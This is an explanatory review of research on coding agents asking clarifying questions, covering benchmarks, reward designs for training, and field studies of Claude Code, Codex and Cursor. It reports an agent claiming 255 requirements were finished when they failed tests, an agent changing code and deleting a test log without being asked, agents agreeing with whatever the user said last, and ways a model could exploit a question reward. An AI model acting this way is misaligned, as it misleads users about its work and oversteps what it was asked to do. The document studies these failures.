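A client in *SWE-Clar* knows everything about the job, but in most companies that knowledge is spread across several people. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places an agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent receives a short handoff note and has to work out the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict.

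The 101 assignments come from 101 real repositories. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, an article on a German technology site, that the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code on average. An agent has eight hours, and the requirements it needs are typically spread over six people. Colleagues may ask it to wait for an answer.

GPT-6 Astra completed 8 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, although each passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour. None of the other nine models completed more than one. Cornelißen reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged no messages to colleagues and obtained about 2% of the requirements those colleagues held.

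To find out how much of the failure came from missing information, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Their test pass rates each rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed more assignments.

GPT-6 Astra had been failing about 37% of the tests, so the complete requirements removed roughly two-fifths of its failures. Seed Evolving had been failing 61%, and the complete requirements removed about a quarter of its failures. These reductions are upper limits on the harm from not asking, because the complete requirements also spared the agents from finding documents, chasing late replies and resolving conflicts between sources.

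An assignment counts as completed only if every test passes, so asking can help an agent pass many more tests without changing the number of assignments it completes. For example, if an assignment has 30 tests and an agent passes each one independently, raising its pass rate from 63% to 79% would raise its chance of completing the assignment from about one in a million to one in 1,200, and it would still almost always fail. The unchanged number of completed assignments shows that missing information was seldom the only thing keeping GPT-6 Astra from finishing one.

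Xuan reports that Claude Opus 5.5 sent an average of 93% of its first questions on a topic to the person responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it didn't always follow up. Cornelißen reports that colleagues put off 450 of its questions and that it never returned to 153 of them. Experiments that use ask_human() or a simulated user who always replies at once can't reveal this problem.

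Other failures came after the agent had the information. Cornelißen reports that 56% of the failed tests that could be traced to a requirement were caused by errors in implementing a requirement Claude already knew. All other stages, including asking, account for at most 44%. Claude also reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests, and an agent that wrongly believes a requirement is finished has no reason to ask about it.

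GPT-5.6 Terra plays all the colleagues, and the study doesn't test whether real ones would respond the same way. The detailed analysis, in which GPT-6 Astra classified behaviour, covers only Claude, so models that ask less may fail for different reasons.

### Users who speak up without being asked

In all of these designs, an agent that stays silent gets no help from the person, whereas real users often look at the work and object. *SWE-Together* (2026) reproduces this behavior by turning recorded sessions between people and coding agents into tasks. The simulated user steps in when the agent's work meets conditions taken from the original session. For example, if the original user complained that an agent had put "0.0.0" where null belonged, the simulated user would complain if a new agent did the same.

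An agent can therefore finish the task without asking anything, but the benchmark separately measures how much correction it needed, a burden on the user that pass@3 doesn't capture. According to the comparison in *SWE-Clar*, three other benchmarks (SWE-Interact, ClarifyCodeBench and ICAE-Bench) vary what the agent is building and when the user speaks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | When the user speaks | What evaluators measure |
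|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyCodeBench | Short programming problems | In reply to questions, before any code | Quality and efficiency of questions, code tests |
| ICAE-Bench | Whole projects built from scratch | In reply to questions, while the agent builds | Share of constraints covered, code tests |
| SWE-Interact | Changes to existing repositories | Reveals requirements gradually and comments on the work | Goals covered in the plan and the code, task checks |
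| *SWE-Together* | Recorded coding sessions | Steps in when preset conditions are met | Correctness of the final code, amount of correction |

### Why the scores have no common scale

GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on HiL-Bench, 67% on SWE-Clar and 8% on SWE-CoWork. The gap between the highest and lowest scores doesn't measure a change in how well the model asks for help, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. A SWE-CoWork assignment is much larger than a HiL-Bench task, and a single failed test is enough to fail either. HiL-Bench also gives each agent three attempts.

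The four main designs in this section differ in what an agent has to do to get information, too:

| Design | Who has the information | When the agent may ask | What asking costs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE | One user with the original issue | At any time, in up to three exchanges | Some of its limited turns, plus an error in the detection test if the issue was complete |
| *LHAW* | One user with the original task | At any time | Nothing in pass@3, though some prompts describe a busy user |
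| *SWE-Clar* | One client with all the requirements | Only before it builds | Nothing, with no limit on questions |
| SWE-CoWork | 26 colleagues and the company's records | Throughout the assignment | Part of its eight hours, sometimes with a wait for the reply |

An agent that asks about everything would do well under SWE-Clar's rules, because the client never tires of answering and the number of questions doesn't affect the score. The same agent would fail half of Ambig-SWE's detection test. In SWE-CoWork, it would also have to work out whom to ask and keep track of who hadn't answered yet.

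One way to allow for different levels of difficulty is to calculate how much of the loss from missing information an agent recovers by asking:

recovered share = (score with questions − score without) ÷ (score with full information − score without)

GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 62% in *SWE-Clar*, and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 58% on the MCP-Atlas variants in *LHAW*. The similar figures don't mean that the two models are about equally good at asking, because Luna had to discover several requirements per task in a single attempt, while Claude had to recover one or two deleted pieces in any of three attempts. *LHAW* also kept only tasks that Claude could solve with full information, which fixed Claude's full-information score at 100%.

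The formula can also give misleading results. On the SWE-Bench Pro variants, GPT-5.2 recovers 116%, partly because its full-information score comes from 75 original tasks and the other two scores from 100 variants of them. In SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra completed as many assignments when it could ask questions as it did with full information. Its recovered share is therefore 100%, provided it would have completed fewer without contact with colleagues, even though the missing requirements still made it fail about 16% of the tests.

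## Experiments that train agents to ask

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to ask better questions. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores every attempt, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Researchers call the score a reward, and they call it verifiable if a program can check it against something fixed, such as hidden tests or a blocker registry.

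The main alternative is imitation, in which the model copies examples of good decisions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a shopping assistant to work out which item a customer means. It describes imitation's drawback as that a model copying an ideal questioner learns what to do in each situation but not how much any decision is worth.

### The reward in HiL-Bench

Scale AI's researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They could have used Ask-F1 itself as the reward, but the model would have received one number at the end of each task, with no sign of which questions had helped. They split the reward into two parts instead:

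- **For each question:** +0.3 if it targets a registered blocker, or −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats one the agent has already resolved.
- **At the end of the task:** the number of blockers found, divided by the number registered.

The totals below are for three very different agents on a task with five blockers. The flooding agent, which asks 50 questions and resolves four blockers, comes from Scale AI's example.

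| Agent | Hits | Misses | Question rewards | Final reward | Total | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Well targeted | 5 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Flooding | 4 | 46 | −3.4 | +0.8 | −2.6 | 14.5% |

The agent that asks well-targeted questions scores highest, as it should. The agent that asks about everything scores below the one that never asks, so a model can't earn a high reward by doing so.

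An agent that over-asks more moderately can still get a positive reward. One that resolves all five blockers with 20 questions gets a reward of 1.0, the same as an agent that asks two perfect questions and guesses the rest. Ask-F1 is 40% for the first agent and 57% for the second. Only the first has any real chance of passing the task, so the reward is arguably the better measure in this case.

How good does an extra question have to be? A hit earns three times what a miss loses, so on the question rewards alone the agent breaks even if one question in four is a hit. But a newly found blocker also raises the final reward by 1/B, where B is the number of blockers in the task. An extra question therefore pays if its chance p of finding a new blocker satisfies:

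p > 0.1 ÷ (0.4 + 1/B)

That works out at 14% for a task with three blockers, 15% for four and 17% for five.

Under Ask-F1, the break-even chance of a hit is half the agent's current score, so it rises as the agent improves. With four blockers, the break-even chance under the training reward is about 15%, so the two rules agree when Ask-F1 is about 31%. For an agent at 80%, a question needs more than a 40% chance of a hit to raise Ask-F1, but only more than 15% to raise the reward. For an agent at 4%, almost any question would raise Ask-F1, but one with a 10% chance of a hit would lower the reward. The researchers say their split preserves the Ask-F1 objective, but this is only roughly true.

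A fixed threshold is closer to the value-of-information rule, in which an agent's past record doesn't affect whether the next question is worthwhile. With four blockers, a hit gives the agent 0.65 more reward than a miss, which is 6.5 times the deduction for a wasted question. If a question takes ten minutes of a colleague's time, the reward suits mistakes that take about 65 minutes to fix. An agent trained on this reward would ask too rarely when a mistake takes days to fix, and too often when it takes five minutes.

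The researchers also set the final reward to zero when the agent finds no blockers, and say that this rule prevents the agent from learning never to ask. The rule has no effect, because zero blockers divided by any number is already zero. The agent's incentive to ask comes from the chance of earning a higher reward, which depends on how good its questions are. A model that starts with a hit rate below about 15% will score better on average by staying silent, so training could teach it not to ask.

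The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent passes the task or when it asks. An agent could write the whole program on guesses, ask five perfect questions just before submitting, ignore the answers and still earn a reward of 2.5. Any rise in pass@3 would therefore be a side effect of better questions, so pass@3 is a useful check on whether the model had learned to exploit the reward.

### Results from thirty test tasks

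The researchers trained one version of the model on SQL tasks and another on software tasks, using 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each domain. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested each version in the other domain too. Elfeki and colleagues print the results in a chart, from which the Ask-F1 scores after training in the other domain appear to be 30% and 12%:

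| Test domain and measure | Before training | Trained in the other domain | Trained in the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| SQL: pass@3 | 11% | – | 24% |
| Software: Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Software: pass@3 | 1% | – | 7% |

On SQL, the trained model, which is much cheaper, had a higher Ask-F1 than GPT-5.4 (32%) and about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (44%), although those two models faced all 150 tasks. On software, it still scored below all four models that Scale AI tested in April.

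If the 150 tasks per domain all came from HiL-Bench, the researchers had no unused tasks left for a second test.

Thirty tasks are too few to measure pass@3 well. Each task is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single round of testing could give a score of 10% or 13.3%, but not the published 11%, 24% or 1%. All four published rates fit a total of 90 runs, with 10, 22, 1 and 6 successes, so they may be average pass rates over three runs of each task rather than the share of tasks solved at least once. They could also be averages over several rounds of testing.

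The gains in solved tasks are weak evidence because they involve so few tasks. If the SQL model went from three solved tasks to seven and still solved the original three, four results changed, all for the better. Even if training had no effect, four changes would all go in the same direction about one time in eight. On the software tasks, a score of 7% is about two solved tasks.

The Ask-F1 results are more reliable because they rest on more observations. Thirty SQL tasks contain about 120 blockers, and 30 software tasks about 107. Blockers in the same task aren't independent, but chance is unlikely to explain the 28-point gain on SQL, and it probably doesn't explain the 17-point gain on software either.

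Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the projects. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks come from only 11 repositories, so the training tasks probably included most of the repositories in the test, unless the researchers deliberately kept them apart. A model trained on a project's tickets may have learned which settings its developers tend to leave out. The transfer results avoid this problem, since practice on racing or hospital databases doesn't teach a model about a software repository. A little under half of the Ask-F1 gain remained after the change of domain (12 of 28 points on SQL and 8 of 17 on software).

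### Working out which information matters

HiL-Bench's reward, like Ask-F1, gives every blocker the same value, but in ordinary bug reports some missing details matter much more than others. In *Asking What Matters* (April 2026), Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much missing details matter, then built those estimates into a reward.

They started with 112 SWE-bench issues that human annotators had rated as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. GPT-5 then wrote three versions of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, hiding different categories in each version. Without asking any questions, an agent solved 23.7% of the 700 rewrites it attempted, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

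To estimate how much each category mattered, the researchers used Shapley values. An item's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the items could be added. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks with neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 40% with only the error message, 25% with only the expected behaviour, and 50% with both:

| Order | Error message adds | Expected behaviour adds |
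|---|---|---|
| Error message first | 20 points | 10 points |
| Expected behaviour first | 25 points | 5 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 22.5 points | 7.5 points |

The two values add up to 30 points, the total gain from having both items. Averaging over the orders matters because the items interact. In this example, each is more useful when the agent already has the other.

The researchers couldn't run every combination of the six categories on every issue, so they trained a statistical model to predict success from the categories an issue contained, and calculated the Shapley values from its predictions. Error information had the highest value, 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour had 0.057 and references to outside material 0.036. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers describe the ranking as a trend. The values are averages of absolute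 sizes, so they show how strongly a category is associated with success or failure, but not whether including it helps.

The researchers conclude that the details people most often leave out are not the ones agents most need, but their figures conflict. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the underspecified issues and error information from 33%, while in a table the two numbers are swapped. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most important, and most of the mismatch they report disappears.

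A question about important information is still useless if the user can't answer it. GPT-5 judged a question answerable if the complete issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. The researchers then looked for features that distinguished answerable questions from the rest, and found four broad patterns:

| Pattern | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | Can you share the stack trace? | In what order does the middleware run? |
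| Ask for an exact value | Which Python version are you using? | What is the best version? |
| Keep the request small | Can you show the problem in ten lines of code? | Can you describe your whole architecture? |
| Ask about something the user can do or see | What happens when you run the tests? | What would happen if you restructured the code? |

These patterns suit people who report bugs in software that others maintain, but a colleague who wrote the middleware could easily say what order it runs in. The answerability test is also stricter than real life in one respect, because a real user can run a command and report a result that was never in the original issue.

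### Training a model on relevance and answerability

The researchers turned these findings into a reward for an 8-billion-parameter model, which they call CLARITI. It writes all its questions before a separate agent starts coding. It first learned to imitate 3,000 examples and then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues. The reward is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

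- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that aren't near-copies of other questions, including questions about other issues.
- **Answerability:** the share that the complete issue answers.
- **Relevance:** the average importance of the categories that the questions target, based on the Shapley values.

A set of questions earns no reward unless it reaches 0.5 on each of the first two scores. Without this requirement, a model could raise its reward by asking for information already in the issue, because such questions would count as answerable.

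Unlike Scale AI's reward, this one has no term for the share of gaps found. All four scores are averages over the questions asked, so one excellent question can score as high as three excellent ones. This favours short lists, though the model still asked more questions after reinforcement learning than before.

The researchers tested the questions on 250 underspecified issues, with answers taken from the complete versions:

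| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI with the full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
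| None needed (complete issue) | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so the important result is that it needed two fewer questions. The researchers say it reached 88% of the agent's score on complete issues, but that figure includes tasks the agent solved without help. Missing information lowered the agent's score by 19.2 points. CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%, and GPT-5's recovered 69%.

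About 26% of CLARITI's questions concerned errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. When a user reported stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a small example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, something few users would know.

The versions trained without one of the scores are harder to interpret. Without the answerability score, the agent solved 24.4% of tasks, which the researchers take as confirmation that unanswerable questions do active harm. But the agent still solved slightly more tasks than it did with no questions. GPT-5 Nano's questions were answerable just as often but led to a solve rate of 29.6%. Answerability varies by only five points across the table, too little to explain the differences in solve rate on its own.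 The number and subject of the questions probably matter more. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is chance.

### A general skill or an expectation of gaps

In their announcement of HiL-Bench, Elfeki and colleagues call transfer the most important finding. They say the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve and to act on it, rather than learning patterns specific to one domain. The transfer results support the claim that what the model learned isn't specific to one domain. The claim that it learned to detect and act on unresolvable uncertainty needs more evidence, because the SQL and software tasks have more in common than the need to notice gaps.

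A model could learn the benchmark's patterns from the SQL tasks, such as the three to five blockers that Scale AI puts in every task. It could then apply those patterns to software tasks without getting better at telling whether a particular requirement is complete.

A greater willingness to ask would also produce some transfer. If the untrained model asked 0.28 questions per software task and 27% of them hit a new blocker, its Ask-F1 would be about 4%. If SQL training led it to ask one question per task with the same hit rate, its Ask-F1 would rise to about 12%, which matches the result. The real hit rates may differ, but a threefold rise doesn't require better detection. Within each domain, however, training raised precision as well as recall. Asking more often would normally lower precision, so this is some evidence that training changed more than the model's willingness to ask.

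The reward gave the model no reason to learn when to stay silent. If an agent asks eight questions on a task with four blockers, and four of the questions address those blockers, it earns 1.8, not far below the 2.2 a perfect agent earns. Asking eight questions on a complete task would earn −0.8 and staying silent would earn 0, but the model never encountered a complete task in training.

Varying the number of gaps in the tasks would show whether a trained model detects gaps or just expects them. Researchers could supply the answers to none, half or all of the blockers in the 30 test tasks, leaving ask_human() available each time. A model that detects gaps should ask fewer questions as it gets more answers, while one that expects gaps would ask about as many each time. Running the untrained model too would show how much of the behaviour came from training. Scale AI's researchers report no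 such test.

The closest published experiment is in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions that a bug fix would change, using 12 vague prompts for every precise one. The reward combined success on the task with the user's preferences and the effort of answering questions. The agent lost 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for one that would take extra work to answer, such as reading code. Sun and colleagues report that the trained agents distinguished vague prompts from precise ones and asked only when necessary.

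This shows that training can teach some restraint, but not that Scale AI's model learned any. Sun and colleagues also made their vague prompts with Ambig-SWE's method, which produces short, easily recognised summaries. Their agents may have learned to ask whenever a prompt has little detail, which wouldn't help with a long ticket that omits one value.

Their experiment also shows that rewarding success alone isn't enough to keep demands on the user low. When they removed the two rewards for treating the user well, the model scored 56.8 on the vague software tasks, about the same as the 56.3 it scored with the full reward. But only 42% of its sessions made low demands on the user, compared with 76% with the full reward.

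Other rewards could easily teach a model to ask by default. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained a model on medical and mathematical questions with missing details or false claims. An answer given too early lost 2 points, while a question that missed every gap lost only 0.8, so during the conversation even a useless question scored better than an early answer. To check for side effects, they used a separate set of requests to measure how often a model asks about vague requests and how often it answers clear ones directly. Both rates are needed because a model that always asks gets a perfect score on the first.

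Trained models can also ask too few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), two trained models asked too few when they could decide when to stop, and they recovered less information than when they had to ask one question for each hidden detail. They had learned to ask better questions but not how many a request needed, so question quality and the decision to stop may need separate training.

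*Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, trains one component on labelled examples to decide whether to ask or answer, and another to write the clarifying question. HiL-Bench's tasks could supply such labels, since each one exists with and without its blockers. A developer would also have to include tasks with only one or two blockers, or the model might learn only to tell heavily edited tickets from untouched ones.

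## What is seen when people work with coding agents

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately left information out of the task, and a program answered the agent's questions. Developers at work leave information out by accident, and they often supply it before the agent asks.

### Nineteen developers and 33 issues

*Sharp Tools*, a Microsoft study by Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), observed 19 professional developers working on 33 open issues. (The conference version is titled *Why AI Agents Still Need You*.) The developers all worked for Microsoft and had already contributed to the open-source projects the issues came from. In early 2025, they used the agent in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In sessions of about an hour, they thought aloud and tried to do everything through the agent, apart from small manual edits. The researchers recorded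 the sessions and labelled the developers' actions and the content of all 269 prompts.

An issue counted as solved if the developer was satisfied enough with the code to submit it, even if they left some tests or configuration for later. The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubting that the bug was real, and solved 16 of the other 29 (55%).

The researchers distinguished between facts that a developer took from the issue or a test log and expert knowledge, which came from the developer's own experience of the project. For example, one developer told the agent, "Usually we don't set an upperbound. I think 3.10 should be fine now." Developers included expert knowledge in 49% of prompts that asked for new code and 65% of prompts that asked the agent to correct its code. The agent therefore received much of this knowledge only after it had written something the developer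 didn't want. HiL-Bench doesn't reproduce this kind of correction, because ask_human() never provides feedback on the agent's work.

Kumar and colleagues counted how often the agent suggested next steps at the end of a response, but not how often it asked clarifying questions. It made suggestions in 62% of responses, and developers replied to only 7% of them. Many were vague, or proposed moving on when the code still needed correcting. A clarifying question in the same place could easily go unread. One developer overlooked a link in a long response and searched the web for it.

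The paper describes seven communication problems, including long-winded explanations and these ineffective suggestions. The agent also did things nobody had asked for. It changed code after 38% of the prompts that didn't ask for code changes, and it ran new tests that deleted a test log while one developer was reading it. Working at the same time as the agent was difficult too. The agent partly duplicated one developer's fix, and other developers just waited for it to finish.

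Three more problems directly affect asking for help. The agent lacked tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and rarely write down, so an agent often can't look it up. It was also overconfident, and an overconfident agent is unlikely to ask. Finally, it agreed with whatever the developer had said last.

Some ways of working went with much higher success rates:

| What the developer did | Issues solved | Issues solved otherwise |
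|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent one part of the task at a time, not the whole issue | 83% | 38% |
| Supplied expert knowledge | 64% (14 of 22) | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Wrote some code by hand | 79% (11 of 14) | 33% (5 of 15) |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 53% (10 of 19) | 60% (6 of 10) |

The working method may not have caused these differences. Developers who understand a problem well can split it up, explain it and write part of the fix, but they might have solved it whichever way they worked. Chance could also play a part with so few issues, since even if expert knowledge made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise about one time in eight. No division of the 29 issues into two groups with 16 successes in total gives rates of 83% and 38%, so the researchers probably counted some issues under both approaches or neither.

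A sample of 19 developers is large enough to reveal common problems but too small to measure how common they are. If a problem affects 15% of developers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one in the sample will run into it. But even for the overall success rate, the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 72%. Most of the participants were new to such agents, and the model is long out of date. Newer models may be less overconfident, but developers probably still explain some requirements only after they see code that violates them.

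### How often Claude Code stops and users interrupt

Usage logs cover far more people, but in less detail. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compared the agent's questions with users' interruptions in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It measured behaviour by turn. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

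Users who have had around 10 sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt it in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped checking each action in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong.

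Claude Code asks for clarification more often as tasks become more complex, and it asks more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Complex tasks also give an agent more occasions to ask. If the most complex tasks involved five times as many decisions as the simplest and the agent asked twice as often, it would be asking less often per decision.

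Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping and interrupting. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
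| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The table's percentages are shares of Claude's reasons for stopping, not of all turns. Asking about vague requests makes up 13% of those reasons and comes closest to what HiL-Bench measures. Some choices between approaches would also fit what it measures, if the ticket's author had a requirement in mind, but others are matters of taste with no single correct answer.

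The interruptions may reveal questions the agent should have asked. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Many more people may wait until the turn ends to send a correction. In the Microsoft study, developers stopped the agent during 11% of prompts, but in 52% of their prompts about code changes, they asked it to refine something it had already written.

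All of these figures come from the company that sells the agent. Privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading the sessions to check Claude's classifications, and outsiders can't check them either.

### How products let an agent ask

An agent can end its turn with a question, as OpenAI notes in its description of Codex. Claude Code also has a dedicated tool, AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, one call can contain up to four questions, each with two to four options, and an application can let the user type a different answer. The agent then waits indefinitely for a reply. Requests for permission to act are a separate kind of call.

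Listing possible answers makes a question quicker to answer, but the agent has to think of them. If "active customers" has four plausible meanings and the agent lists two, a hurried user may pick the closer one instead of typing the right meaning.

Questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude explores the code and asks before it proposes a plan. Subagents, which handle parts of the work for the main agent, can't use the tool, so their questions can reach the user only through the main agent.

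Codex has a similar tool, request_user_input. Rao's *Feat: request user input tool*, the code change that introduced it, allows the model up to three questions but tells it to prefer one unless several independent decisions block its progress. Codex can now also ask questions while it keeps working. Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes an agent that is restructuring code and needs to know whether a renamed symbol must remain backward-compatible. Without this feature, the agent has to stop or leave a comment in a file that the user may not read in time.

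OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its newest flagship model, describes how the model is meant to handle missing information. Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but keeps waiting on consequential decisions.

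That is close to the value-of-information rule, but it is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unclear instructions better than earlier models. It gives no figures for how many of Astra's questions were necessary or how many of its assumptions were right, and Astra's HiL-Bench score doesn't show either.

### Waiting, absence and wrong answers

Unlike ask_human(), a developer may have gone to lunch. Suppose an agent starts a job that takes three hours of work, and the developer leaves for three hours. Ten minutes in, the agent needs an answer that affects 40% of the work:

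| What the agent does | When the job is finished |
|---|---|
| Pauses until the developer returns | After 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Does the other 60%, then waits | After 4 hours 12 minutes |
| Guesses correctly | After 3 hours |
| Guesses wrongly and redoes the affected 40% | After 4 hours 12 minutes, plus any clean-up |

Here, even a wrong guess takes less time than a full pause, but only if the agent can undo its work cleanly and the developer finds out about the guess. Undoing work may be harder than it looks, which is one possible reason agents in *SWE-Clar* did worse when they asked questions while building.

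Anthropic faced this trade-off in 2026. Thariq, who maintains AskUserQuestion, wrote on Hacker News that users had complained about questions blocking long jobs. One commenter had left Claude Code to work for hours and returned to find a question from early in the job. Thariq's solution was to let the agent continue if nobody answered. The time limit was 60 seconds, according to timonweb's *make claude code wait for your answer again*, by a developer who had noticed the agent answering its own questions. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code* explains that when time runs out, the agent takes whichever option is currently selected.

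The change angered users, some of whom relied on the questions as a safety check. Anthropic then turned the time limit off by default. Codex questions can also resolve automatically after 60 seconds, according to a software vendor's blog post, *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026). In a Cursor forum post, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user complained that answers submitted after the time limit didn't reach the model.

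An agent's question might never get an answer, because sometimes no human is involved in its work. Anthropic estimates that humans are involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents take through its public API, about half of which are for software work. It warns that this estimate is probably too high, so the share with no human involved is probably more than 27%.

People also give wrong answers, though neither Microsoft nor Anthropic measured how often. One developer in the Microsoft study complained that the agent would revert a change as soon as someone said it was wrong, so a mistaken reply could go straight into the code. Another got better results by asking the agent whether a change had any drawbacks, which let it disagree. People often sound unsure even when they are right, as in "I think 3.10 should be fine now", and the agent has to decide whether to check the answer.

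Users can answer by accident. In the discussion that Thariq joined, several people reported that clicking the terminal window to focus it had selected an option.

How much a question interrupts a developer depends on what they are doing. In the Microsoft study, developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts, and a question hardly interrupts someone who is already watching. That figure is probably higher than normal, because the developers knew researchers were observing them. A developer who has moved on to another task has to stop, recall the first task, and later find their place again in the second. Neither study measured how long this takes, so neither provides a realistic value for the cost term in the decision rule.

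*ASPI*, a 2026 paper from Scale Labs, links asking for clarification to greater exposure to prompt injection, a security problem in which an agent treats outside text as instructions.

### How often real tasks have gaps

Field observations and benchmarks both show that agents often start building without information they need. Agents score higher on benchmarks when they are given that information, and developers in the Microsoft study who supplied expert knowledge solved more issues. The main difference is that in most benchmarks, nobody steps in when an agent doesn't ask. A low benchmark score therefore overstates how often an attentive developer would end up with the wrong code, but it doesn't include the time the developer would spend correcting the agent.

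Claude Code also seems to behave differently on HiL-Bench than in Anthropic's logs. With its default settings, it solved hardly any of the benchmark's tasks, while on complex tasks in the logs it asks questions more often than users interrupt it. Both results can be right, because if users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, an agent can ask somewhat more often than that and still ask nothing in most turns.

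Neither kind of evidence gives the share of real tasks with a gap that only a person can fill. Benchmark designers choose that share themselves, and in HiL-Bench it is 100%. Usage logs record questions, which also depend on the agent's habits:

share of tasks with a question = g · h + (1 − g) · f

Here g is the share of tasks with such a gap, h is the share of those tasks on which the agent asks, and f is the share of all other tasks on which it asks anyway. If an agent asked questions on 10% of tasks, any of these explanations would fit:

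| Tasks with a gap (g) | Agent asks when there is a gap (h) | Agent asks when there is none (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | about 8% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |

Users interrupt only when they notice something wrong, so adding interruptions doesn't solve the problem. In the Microsoft study, developers supplied expert knowledge on 22 of the 29 issues (76%), but the researchers didn't test whether the agent could have found that knowledge in the code or managed without it. The developers had also chosen most of the issues themselves, from projects they knew well.

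To estimate g directly, researchers could take a random sample of tickets before anyone starts work on them. An engineer with access only to the ticket and the repository would list every decision they leave open and the reasonable choices for each. The ticket's author would then mark any unacceptable choices. A ticket with at least one such choice has a gap that an agent should ask about, unless a mistake would be very quick to fix.
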